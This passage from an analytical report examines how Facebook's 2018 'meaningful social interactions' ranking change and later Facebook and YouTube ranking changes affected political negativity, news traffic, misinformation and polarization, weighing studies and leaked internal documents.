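Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with parties in Europe. The social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed the shift to the ranking change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on their opponents got the most engagement, and said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties said that engagement with positive posts and policy posts had collapsed.

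These reports are valuable because they describe how Facebook's ranking affected the supply of posts as well as their order. The parties watched which posts did well and changed what they wrote. This is how Goodhart's law works when the people being measured can respond. However, the reports are secondhand, and a party that campaigns nastily has an interest in blaming an algorithm.

Data from Poland only partly support the parties' account. In an analysis for the Washington Post, which Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted, the Polish firm Sotrender examined the major parties' official Facebook pages. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares, whereas before, a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, three years before MSI. The governing Law and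 Justice party posted more positive messages on its main page after 2018. Sotrender's founder, Dominik Batorski, pointed out that much of the fighting happened outside the official pages.

Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) had coders classify 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in 12 countries during the 2019 European Parliament campaign, the year after the change. Negative posts were less common than positive and neutral ones but were shared more. The incentive to attack that parties had complained about therefore existed in 2019. The study doesn't cover an earlier campaign, so it can't show that the incentive was new.

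### Traffic to news sites

Facebook had warned publishers that it would show fewer of their posts, and many lost readers. Comscore, a firm that tracks web use, estimated that from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. The analytics company Parse.ly reports in *Facebook's biggest losers* that traffic from Facebook fell by more than half in less than a year.

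Publishers' losses of Facebook traffic were uneven. *Facebook Friends?*, a study from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, cites an estimate from early 2018 that Facebook traffic to publishers had fallen only 6% since the beginning of January. It also describes LittleThings, a site for women that closed at the end of February and said its unpaid traffic from Facebook had dropped 75%. The study found that nonprofit news organizations generally lost traffic too, but that their losses varied more than those large commercial outlets had reported.

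None of these figures accounts for the traffic the sites would have lost anyway. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, used Twitter for comparison, tracking 136 news sites that received visitors from both platforms monthly from August 2017 to March 2018. A fall in visits from Facebook but not from Twitter could be an effect of Facebook's ranking, while a fall in both would probably mean that people had lost interest in the news. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that traffic from the two platforms would have changed by the same proportion without the ranking change.

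They found no detectable effect of the switch to posts from friends and family. Their best estimate was a 4% drop in visits from Facebook relative to Twitter, with a margin of error from a drop of about 19% to a rise of about 14%. An earlier and much less famous change seemed to matter more. In December 2017 Facebook had begun to demote "engagement bait", posts that openly ask for likes, votes or shares. Visits from Facebook then fell by about 14% relative to Twitter, mainly at the most recently founded sites, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The paper also gives the drop as 24%, but its coefficient of −0.149 works out at 14%.

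Chiou and Tucker suggest that much news reaches people through friends who share articles, which the new ranking wouldn't have hurt. Or two months of data may have been too few, since Mosseri had announced that the updates would arrive over several months and the study ends in March. The study is evidence against an immediate collapse in news traffic across the industry, but it is compatible with a slower decline. It also doesn't show which stories people read, and a site could keep all of its visitors while publishing angrier articles.

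### Political posts and political attitudes

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, conclude that the 2018 cut in public content dramatically raised the political share of feeds by reducing non-political posts, without adding political ones. They recruited 1,115 American users, obtained lists of the public pages and groups they followed, and collected about 193 million posts from a random tenth of those pages and groups. Political posts made up about 18% of the total over the decade to 2023.

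In a hypothetical example, a user who could see 18 political posts and 82 others has a political share of 18%. If the others fall to 50, the share rises to 26% even though the number of political posts hasn't changed. Zaman and colleagues measured what the followed pages and groups published, not what Facebook put in each person's feed, so their result is better evidence about the supply of posts than about the ranking.

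American conservatives at first thought that the change was aimed at them. In June 2018 Republican leaders took complaints about it to Facebook executives. A study of local parties later found a shift in the other direction. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, compared posts by county-level Republican and Democratic parties across the country. The data ran from January 2016 to August 2021 and included the parties' Twitter accounts. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, an interview with two of the researchers, gives the number of times people shared the parties' Facebook posts:

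| Period | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2018 | 150,862 | 222,297 |
| January to June 2019 | 1,684,586 | 800,659 |

Shares of Democratic posts grew to 3.6 times their earlier number and shares of Republican posts to 11 times, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers used a statistical model to date the jump to the fall of 2018. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022), there was no matching jump on Twitter.

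Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the conclusion "implausible". It argued that MSI had reduced public content, including posts by parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election season. The comparison with Twitter partly addresses the second point, because the same election was going on there, but the parties' supporters on Twitter may have been different people who reacted differently to the campaign.

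The timing is a bigger problem, because Facebook announced MSI on 11 January 2018 and Democrats were ahead in the table's first period, nearly all of which came after the announcement. A gradual rollout might explain a short delay. But for the gap to open in the fall, either Facebook would have had to adjust the ranking again, or Republican parties and their supporters would have had to learn gradually what the new formula rewarded. Reuning has said that the researchers can't identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

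Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, also look for effects on people's attitudes. They begin with a model in which a post earns 1 point when someone clicks on it and a bonus when that person also likes or reshares it. Posts with more points rank higher and so get more clicks. The model assumes that people with extreme views are more likely than moderates to like and reshare.

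Suppose a moderate post gets 100 clicks and 5 reshares, and an extreme post gets 60 clicks and 30 reshares. With no bonus for reshares, the moderate post leads by 100 to 60. With a bonus of 2 points per reshare, the extreme post leads by 120 to 110 and begins to collect more clicks as well. In the model, a larger bonus always increases engagement, but it also increases misinformation and polarization. If moderates shared more readily than extremists, however, the same bonus would favor moderate posts.

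Germano and colleagues compare survey answers from before and after the 2018 change. In Italy they compare people who form their opinions through the internet with people who don't, and in the United States they compare Facebook users with non-users. They conclude that the change contributed to more extreme views and greater affective polarization.

This is more direct evidence on attitudes than the sharing counts, but people weren't randomly assigned to use Facebook. Italy held a general election in March 2018 and the United States held midterm elections in November. If elections affect people who follow politics online more than they affect others, the two groups' attitudes would have diverged that year even under the old formula. The American comparison is somewhat better targeted because it singles out Facebook users.

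### Facebook's reply

Facebook's spokespeople answered most of these reports similarly, saying that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions. They pointed to research finding that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Dani Lever told the Washington Post that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and that it isn't. In a statement in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021), the company also said that engaging with friends and family on Facebook is better for people's well-being than the alternative.

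This is a good answer to the claim that MSI created political hostility, but few of the internal critics had claimed that. They had written that the formula rewarded angry and sensational posts, and that publishers and parties were therefore producing more of them. Both claims can be true where overall polarization is flat.

Zuckerberg objected that Facebook had no motive to promote anger, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. That is a fair point about intentions, but the formula could promote anger without anyone intending it, because it gave points for comments and angry posts get comments. Lever also warned that counts of reactions and comments don't measure how many people saw a post. This weakens the outside studies, which had to rely on public counts because Facebook didn't publish data on reach.

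Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, gave the Journal a different defense, which comes close to the optimization explanation. He said that any optimization will get exploited in some ways, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce the damage. Some of Facebook's data scientists in effect disagreed, proposing changes to particular terms in the ranking objective, such as downstream MSI, the credit a post received for interactions expected further along a chain of reshares.

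### What a before-and-after comparison can't separate

Facebook changed its ranking in several ways at about the same time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists the company's announcements with their dates. Facebook began demoting engagement bait on 18 December 2017, announced MSI on 11 January 2018 and said on 19 January that it would favor trusted news sources. It also boosted local news, first in the United States and then, in late March, in other countries. Chiou and Tucker date the friends-and-family change to the end of January, so their estimate also includes the effects of the changes to trusted and local news. The engagement-bait rule and MSI also had opposing effects on posts that solicited comments, because the rule demoted those posts and MSI rewarded any comments they got.

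The effects of political events are just as hard to separate from those of MSI. The cybersecurity firm Constella Intelligence found that the share of insults and threats on Spanish Facebook pages about public affairs rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began in the fall of 2017, before MSI existed, with the clashes over Catalan independence. A constitutional crisis could make people ruder on any platform.

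The change also replaced one kind of engagement ranking with another. Mosseri's announcement acknowledged that Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to decide how high a post should appear, and a spokeswoman later told CNN that MSI was no "sea change". The episode therefore can't show how either formula compares with an unranked feed. If feeds became angrier, the simplest explanation is that the new weights were worse than the old ones, as the metric explanation implies. But Facebook may also have become better at predicting comments during 2018, which would have increased optimization pressure. No published account reports how accurate the predictions were before and after the change.

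Comparing places or people at the same date would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could compare party posts in the 11 countries where Facebook mixed MSI with more video to those in similar countries where it didn't, although Facebook picked the 11 because of how MSI was performing. The company also had a holdout group. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists an internal document about a survey of users in a 2018 ranking holdout. Elections and news would affect holdout users and everyone else, but both groups would still be reading posts from publishers and parties that had adapted to the new formula.

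## Facebook's internal tests of single ranking signals

Facebook used holdout groups to test MSI as a whole. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2018 comparison found that MSI ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. These results are hard to reconcile with the complaints about feed quality that summer, unless people were complaining about something both groups saw, such as angrier posts from publishers that had adapted to MSI.

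Comparing two whole formulas can't show which term caused the harm, but Facebook's staff also ran narrower tests in which they changed only one term. Such a change leaves the ranking almost as strict, so a fall in harm would suggest that the changed term had caused some of it, as the metric explanation implies.

### Credit for a chain of reshares

Downstream MSI gave a story extra credit in a user's feed for the comments and reshares predicted from people it might reach through that user. For example, if Ben reshared a story by his friend Ana, his friend Carla might pass it on to people who have never heard of Ana. The story's ranking in Ben's feed therefore took into account the comments and reshares predicted from Carla and everyone after her, as well as how likely Ben was to like the story or comment on it.

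Facebook hasn't published the exact calculation, but a simplified version would be:

**score = points expected from Ben + (chance that Ben reshares × points expected further down the chain)**

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Post | Points expected from Ben | Chance that Ben reshares | Points down the chain if he does | Score with downstream MSI | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
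| Holiday photograph | 3 | 0.01 | 20 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Health rumor | 2 | 0.10 | 40 | 6 | 2 |

Ben would respond more to the photograph, but the rumor ranks higher in his feed because of what strangers might do with it. Downstream MSI is therefore a poor guide to what Ben himself would value, even if the predictions are perfect.

Long reshare chains also appeared to carry a lot of false content. Social Media Today cites a study in which 38% of views of link posts with misinformation, and 65% of views of photo misinformation, came after two reshares. For content from Facebook Pages in general, about 20% of views came at that depth or beyond. In April 2019, according to Hagey and Horwitz, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Other data scientists later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests,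 reducing it for civic and health posts helped reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those posts in spring 2020.

Hagey and Horwitz don't say how large the reduction was. It is also unclear whether Facebook deleted the term or replaced it with another signal. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues' index of leaked documents, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, lists a launch note called "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". If Facebook did replace the term, the new signal may have caused part of the reduction.

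In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, briefed Zuckerberg on extending the change to other posts. She wrote afterwards that he didn't think Facebook could "go broad" with it. He was open to testing it, but Facebook wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

How strict this condition was depends on what counted as material. It was a strange way to judge this change, because downstream MSI favored posts that people would share and comment on, and removing it would probably lower MSI whether or not users were better off. In Zuckerberg's defense, fewer comments could also mean fewer conversations between friends, and Facebook was already making changes where the danger seemed greatest, on civic and health posts and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

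TIME describes another proposal from the same month, to demote pages that practiced "manufactured virality". These pages accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views, so a view of one of their posts was about 7.6 times as likely to be misinformation as a view of another page's post. After hearing from Zuckerberg, staff gave priority to projects with a "clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told TIME that researchers did pursue the idea and that the initial results showed no significant impact. Acting on a signal can make little difference even when the signal is strongly associated with misinformation, so a rejected proposal isn't necessarily a good one.

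### The declining weight of the angry reaction

Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, which Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reconstructed from the leaked documents:

| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | All emoji reactions had the same weight |
| 2018 | 4 | All emoji reactions fell to 4 |
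| 2020 | 1.5 | All emoji reactions fell to 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" rose to 2, and single-character comments stopped counting |

The main objection to the original weight was that an angry reaction is ambiguous. Zuckerberg once suggested to a user that the angry face could express dislike of a post, but clicking it led the ranker to show more such posts. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality civic news, civic misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. Managers dropped a staff proposal to weight emotions differently at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Facebook was reluctant to decide that one emotion was worth more than another, and some employees argued that anger could be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

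After the weight fell to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users received less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one document, users' level of activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all.

Critics thought the Washington Post article exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all five new reactions had received the higher weight, and the Cato Institute argued that "love" had far more influence because people used it 25 to 30 times as often. The totals in a 2020 document support the critics. Each week, people used the angry reaction 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At 1.5 points per reaction, angry reactions would supply less than 1% of the points from these three sources.

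But a small share of all points can decide the order of some posts. Suppose one post has 100 likes and 200 angry reactions, and another has 300 likes and one angry reaction. If a like counts for one point and an angry reaction for 1.5, the first post leads by 400 points to 301.5. If angry reactions count for zero, it trails by 100 to 300. Because angry reactions were concentrated on bad posts, no longer counting them could affect those posts and leave most of the feed unchanged, which would also explain why activity held up.

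The result favors the metric explanation, since a small change in weights reduced three kinds of bad content while Facebook continued to rank by engagement. But the published account gives no effect sizes. Facebook changed the value of "love" and of very short comments at the same time (a single full stop had been worth 15 likes), so some of the improvement may have come from those changes unless the data scientists tested the angry weight separately. The reported results also don't include political hostility, the harm people most often associate with the angry face.

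The documents also describe a problem that changing one weight would not necessarily fix. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. An integrity demotion that halved a score would push most posts far down the feed, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top. Demotions therefore had the least effect on the posts that the ranker scored highest, which is closer to what the optimization explanation implies. Very high weights made such scores easier to reach. Live video could receive a weight of 600, which, according to an internal document, was part of the reason several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

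### The "Big Levers" experiment

A more ambitious test, planned in an internal Facebook note titled *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, compared three ways of slowing the spread of reshared posts. The note probably dates from March 2021, because it treats the removal of downstream MSI from civic and health posts as already done. A team working on societal violence wanted measures that Facebook could use in a crisis, including in countries where it had few fact-checkers and its automated classifiers missed many harmful posts.

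All three measures were "content-agnostic", meaning they applied regardless of a post's content. The team thought these measures caught the most content that might lead to violence and would be easier to defend than judgments about individual posts.

| Lever | Change to the feed | Effects the team considered proven |
|---|---|---|
| Reshare speed limit | Slows posts that are moving quickly down a chain of reshares | Less misinformation and viral inflammatory content |
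| Reshare depth demotion | Lowers the rank of posts at a depth of two or more reshares | Less misinformation and inflammatory content |
| Downstream MSI removal | Stops rewarding any post for interactions expected down the chain | Less misinformation |

The team planned to assign 3% of users across three test conditions and 1% to a control group, in most of the countries that Facebook ranked as most at risk, excluding the United States. They planned to run the experiment for a month and measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", MSI and sessions (visits to Facebook). Including essential content is sensible because a rule that slows every fast-moving post could also slow an evacuation notice.

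The results of the experiment are not public. They would be valuable because only one of the three interventions, removing downstream MSI, changes the ranking objective. The speed limit and the depth demotion keep downstream MSI in the formula but limit which posts benefit from it. If removing downstream MSI worked as well as the other two, that would be good evidence for the metric explanation. If only the speed limit worked, the problem might be that posts spread too fast for moderators to keep up, regardless of the ranking objective.

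The team hoped to find the best "lever or combination of levers", but if each of the three conditions tested one lever, the experiment couldn't show how the levers worked together. It would probably also have understated the effect of a full launch. If Facebook assigned users independently and put only 1% of them in a condition, about 97% (0.99³) of chains of three resharers would include nobody in that condition. Most harmful posts would travel almost as far as before and could still reach the test users.

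A colleague commenting on the note asked whether the link between reshare depth and inflammatory content had been shown only in the United States. The reply cited analysis from India and Indonesia, and said that demoting deeply reshared posts had reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. It also said the new experiment would provide "more robust data". The team therefore had reason to expect the ranking changes to work abroad, but regarded its own evidence as incomplete.

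Nobody outside Facebook can tell how typical the leaked tests are. Haugen shared more than 1,300 documents, and Cameron and colleagues published some of them after a committee of outside experts had reviewed and redacted them. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, Zuckerberg suggested that the documents were cherry-picked to give a misleading picture. The leak could well overrepresent changes that reduced harm but met resistance from managers. For example, the disappointing results on manufactured virality became public through a spokesman's reply. But staff wrote these notes to help colleagues decide what to launch, so they had reasons to get the direction of an effect right. The lack of effect sizes is a more serious problem, because a 1% fall in misinformation would imply that the old weight had caused much less harm than a 30% fall would.

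### Quality ratings and retention

Other companies have tested signals that don't depend on engagement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A quality rating gives a post the same score for every viewer, such as how likely it is to be clickbait, and may come from paid raters, a classifier or fixed rules. An item-level survey asks a user about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. Most platforms add these signals to predicted engagement rather than replacing it. Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organizers, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that probably nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015.

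Participants in the workshop generally believed that many quality ratings improve retention, meaning how often people choose to come back. Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout", which gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, supports this belief. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

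The usual launch test of one or two weeks could have counted against the quality terms in both cases. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta researcher who also worked on the paper, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years. This makes the downside of Zuckerberg's condition for downstream MSI look larger, because a loss of MSI in a short test wouldn't show that users would be less active in the long run.

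These results don't show that quality and engagement always go together in the long run. The account of the Facebook holdout gives no figure for the two-year decline, and the holdout's largest effects came from switching off the ranking terms that demoted clickbait and sites overloaded with ads. People may tire of misleading headlines but still enjoy political insults for years.

### Asking users about posts

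Surveys can show what a click meant. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop on alternatives to engagement were already using item-level surveys, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use as "far from pervasive". The platforms that attended were probably more interested in such alternatives than most, which may explain the difference.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook later used a signal that was easier to collect, clicks on the X that hides a post, to predict which posts people would dislike. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, and the survey measure of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Both the content classifiers' results and users' own assessments improved in this second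 test, which makes it less likely that the harm had merely shifted to a kind nobody measured.

Some of this agreement may come from how companies choose their survey questions. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing quality ratings. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Ranking on those answers would then reduce misinformation, but this would be little evidence that ranking on an independently chosen survey would do the same.

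At the time of the workshop, there was no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have since published some from Meta in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked users of a large platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the video they had just been shown, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They then trained a model to predict the answers. They boosted videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38, and left the other scores unchanged.

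In a 14-day randomized test of the survey signal, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, or about three extra sessions for every 10,000. Reports of content fell by 1.36%, and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. The signal therefore reduced complaints without reducing visits, but the gain in retention was tiny and barely distinguishable from zero.

The choice of question seems to have mattered a great deal. Bakhshi and colleagues also tested how well each survey predicted whether a user would return the next day. Adding answers about returning raised a prediction model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding answers about whether the video was worth the user's time left it at 78%. The survey about returning therefore best served the platform's goal of getting users to return. But a person can intend to come back to a feed without thinking it is good for them, as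 might the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who can't stop eating chips.

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking experiments seldom detect effects on well-being and polarization, which are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A platform at the workshop reported that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that raising their general well-being was quite difficult. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on broad measures of well-being.

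An experiment needs about 6,300 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people compared two entire ranking formulas and could have detected a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. Changing the weight of one emoji would probably affect well-being much less, so even Facebook would struggle to measure the effect.

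## Other platform-wide changes of target at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube and Facebook have also changed what their rankers optimize for across whole platforms or countries. If the optimization explanation is right, each new target may reduce the old harm but should eventually cause a new one.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favored videos that people were likely to click on. In a post for video makers that year, YouTube acknowledged that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, for example with suggestive thumbnails, even if viewers soon stopped watching. The new target was the time a viewer would spend watching the next video and the ones after it, which required predicting further ahead than a single response.

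According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, views plunged after the switch, but just as many people visited the site. By May, the average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Other changes to the site during that year may have contributed to the increase.

Watch time was the new target, so its increase shows mainly that the ranking change worked as intended. YouTube took the increase as a sign that people were happier with what they found, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions can leave users worse off. YouTube also reported "less clicking, more watching", which suggests that clickbait had become less successful, but it didn't publish a count of misleading thumbnails.

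Within months, video makers were trying to exploit the new metric, though some had misunderstood it. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire, because it was rewarding a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

### Satisfaction and borderline videos

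YouTube changed its recommender again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019). The company judged satisfaction from signals including viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was also working on a measure called "quality watch time", and executives had begun to talk about rewarding videos for responsibility.

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Its examples included videos that claim the earth is flat or make blatantly false claims about the 9/11 attacks. The change affected less than 1% of videos. People could still find these videos through search, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. This was an integrity demotion and did not change the ranker's metric.

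In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported the result of more than 30 such changes. In the United States, non-subscribers spent an average of 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos. YouTube (2019) calculated this by comparing 28 days in September and October with the time when it first began to act. By March 2021, it had extended the changes to other countries.

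The 70% figure covers only viewing that came from recommendations to non-subscribers. Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline videos, 40 of them through these recommendations and 60 through subscriptions, searches and links. A 70% cut in those 40 hours leaves 12, so total viewing falls by 28%, to 72 hours. If some viewers subscribed to the channels they missed, total viewing would fall by less. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline, and it reported no control group.

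Outsiders could not easily check the figure. ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, pointed out that little was publicly known about who watched potentially harmful videos or how much recommendations promoted them, so it collected browsing data from survey participants. The demotion didn't affect subscriptions or outside links, the routes to extreme channels that Milli and colleagues had noted.

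For its *YouTube Regrets Report*, Mozilla asked volunteers to flag videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021 they flagged 3,362 videos from 91 countries, and 71% of the reports were about videos that YouTube had recommended. Mozilla concluded that the algorithm was the problem, but that follows only if recommendations made up much less than 71% of the volunteers' viewing. The volunteers were also self-selected. The report shows that recommendations still led people to such videos after the demotion, but it can't show whether they did so less often, because there was no similar count from before 2019.

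By 2019 YouTube had been using satisfaction signals for about three years, so it is harder to blame borderline videos on ranking by watch time than to blame clickbait on ranking by clicks. The problem may have begun under watch time and continued after the change, or people may simply have wanted to watch conspiracy videos.

### Facebook's separate feed for publishers

On 19 October 2017, Facebook began a test that split the feed in two in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. Posts from friends and family stayed in the main feed, while posts from Pages, the public profiles of publishers, businesses and celebrities, moved to a feed called Explore. The test therefore changed which posts were candidates for the main feed. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) reports that Pages could get back into the main feed by buying ads.

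In the first days of the test, the Guatemalan publishers Soy502 and Nómada reported that their traffic had fallen by 66% and 57%, and a third, Plaza Pública, reported a 48% fall in visits from Facebook. Plaza Pública's director said that political turmoil had made traffic very unusual in the preceding weeks.

Nieman Lab's *What (if anything) do Facebook’s News Feed changes mean for fake news?* (2018) describes charts by Filip Struhárik, social media editor of the Slovak news site Denník N, in which interactions with mainstream news pages and fake-news pages both dipped when the test began. The fake-news pages soon recovered and ended up with more interactions than before, but the mainstream pages still hadn't recovered by January. The Slovak Spectator (2018) reported that Slovak media had lost up to 50% of their interactions on average, and that serious outlets suffered more than sites spreading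 hatred and disinformation.

Struhárik's explanation was that news now depended on users to share it, and "people usually don't share boring news with boring facts". If he was right, the test somewhat supports the supply-and-demand explanation, because users preferred to share sensational stories. But Facebook was still ranking the main feed, so its formula could also have favored those stories.

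The evidence from Bolivia is weaker. During judicial elections in December, a widely shared post falsely claimed that votes would count only if voters put an X next to the candidate's name, but similar hoaxes also circulate during elections in countries with an ordinary feed.

Facebook ended the test on 1 March 2018 (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*). In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018) wrote that, in surveys, people were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and having two feeds didn't help them connect more with friends and family. He said users had also complained that important information was harder to find. He gave no survey figures and didn't mention false news. He thought the recent change to MSI was a better way to show people more from their friends.

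The head of Khmerload, a Cambodian site that lost half its reach, suggested that Facebook should have tested the idea on only part of a country's population. With random assignment, the rest of the population would have been a proper comparison group.

### Political posts after 2021

In February 2021, a month after the Capitol riot, Facebook began showing fewer political posts to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company post updated until 2025, explained that people didn't want politics to take over their feeds.

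Facebook then changed the ranking weights for posts about politics and current events. From August 2021 it gradually expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares and more to predicted negative feedback. In May 2022, Stepanov and Gupta reported that people whose feeds used the new ranking said they saw less content they didn't find valuable. Facebook adopted the change worldwide that July. In April 2023 it announced that it was giving more weight to survey-based signals and taking steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row.

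The Wall Street Journal later obtained documents about a harsher measure that Facebook had not announced. According to an extract on Election Law Blog, Zuckerberg and the board told staff in late 2021 to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of publishers that Facebook considered high-quality, such as CNN and Fox News, then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraisers fell, and users disliked the change.

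The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports that an internal analysis concluded that heavily demoting political content would come at a "high and inefficient cost". The Washington Times (2023) reports that Meta had chosen a more gradual approach by the summer of 2022. A spokeswoman said the company had tested various approaches and settled on changes that reduced politics "while giving people the experiences they want". Political content fell from 6% of views around the 2020 election to less than 3%, according to documents quoted by Social Media Today.

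The reweighting and the topic demotion overlapped in time, so it is hard to attribute the results to either one. Their effects should differ, though, because lowering the weight of comments mostly affects posts that provoke people, while a rule against a topic also demotes sober reports about it. The documented complaints followed the topic rule, so they are weak evidence that the new weights failed.

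Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop limiting political posts. *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, states that the company will treat political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts that users don't follow. The policy lists no ranking weights, so it is unclear whether predicted comments and shares regained their old influence.

### How much visibility news lost

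*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* uses data on 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025, and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. For comparison, it includes about 396,000 posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, such as Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. The researchers sorted the news outlets into three roughly equal groups by quality, using scores based partly on fact-checkers' ratings.

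The table compares reactions per post from April 2020 to March 2021, when news was at a peak, with those from mid-2023 to early 2024, when it was at its lowest.

| Pages | Change in reactions per post | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All news | −78% | −85% to −68% |
| Low-quality news | −86% | −93% to −73% |
| Medium-quality news | −65% | −82% to −30% |
| High-quality news | −79% | −89% to −61% |
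| Non-news | +78% | +5% to +199% |

The news organizations didn't post less, and visits to their websites, where data were available, fell much less than reactions did. The two significant drops came around the worldwide rollout in 2022 and the further changes in 2023. Facebook's ranking therefore seems very likely to have caused much of the fall in reactions.

The size of the effect is less certain, partly because the starting period includes a presidential election and the first year of the pandemic. Measured from the quieter period between March 2018 and April 2020, reactions per news post fell by two thirds, from about 1,550 to 517. The comparison pages may also have gained from the change, since other posts had to fill the space that news left. If so, comparing the two groups overstates the loss.

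Reactions are also an imperfect measure of views. Facebook was demoting the posts most likely to provoke comments and shares, so the remaining posts probably drew fewer reactions per view. Reactions to news could therefore have fallen faster than views of it.

Reliable and unreliable outlets had almost equal losses. Low-quality outlets lost somewhat more than average, but from a higher peak, because they had drawn the most reactions around elections. The Journal's documents instead show reliable publishers losing more. One source measures reactions and the other measures views, and they cover different periods and may classify outlets differently. Both imply that reducing political content was a poor way to separate good reporting from bad.

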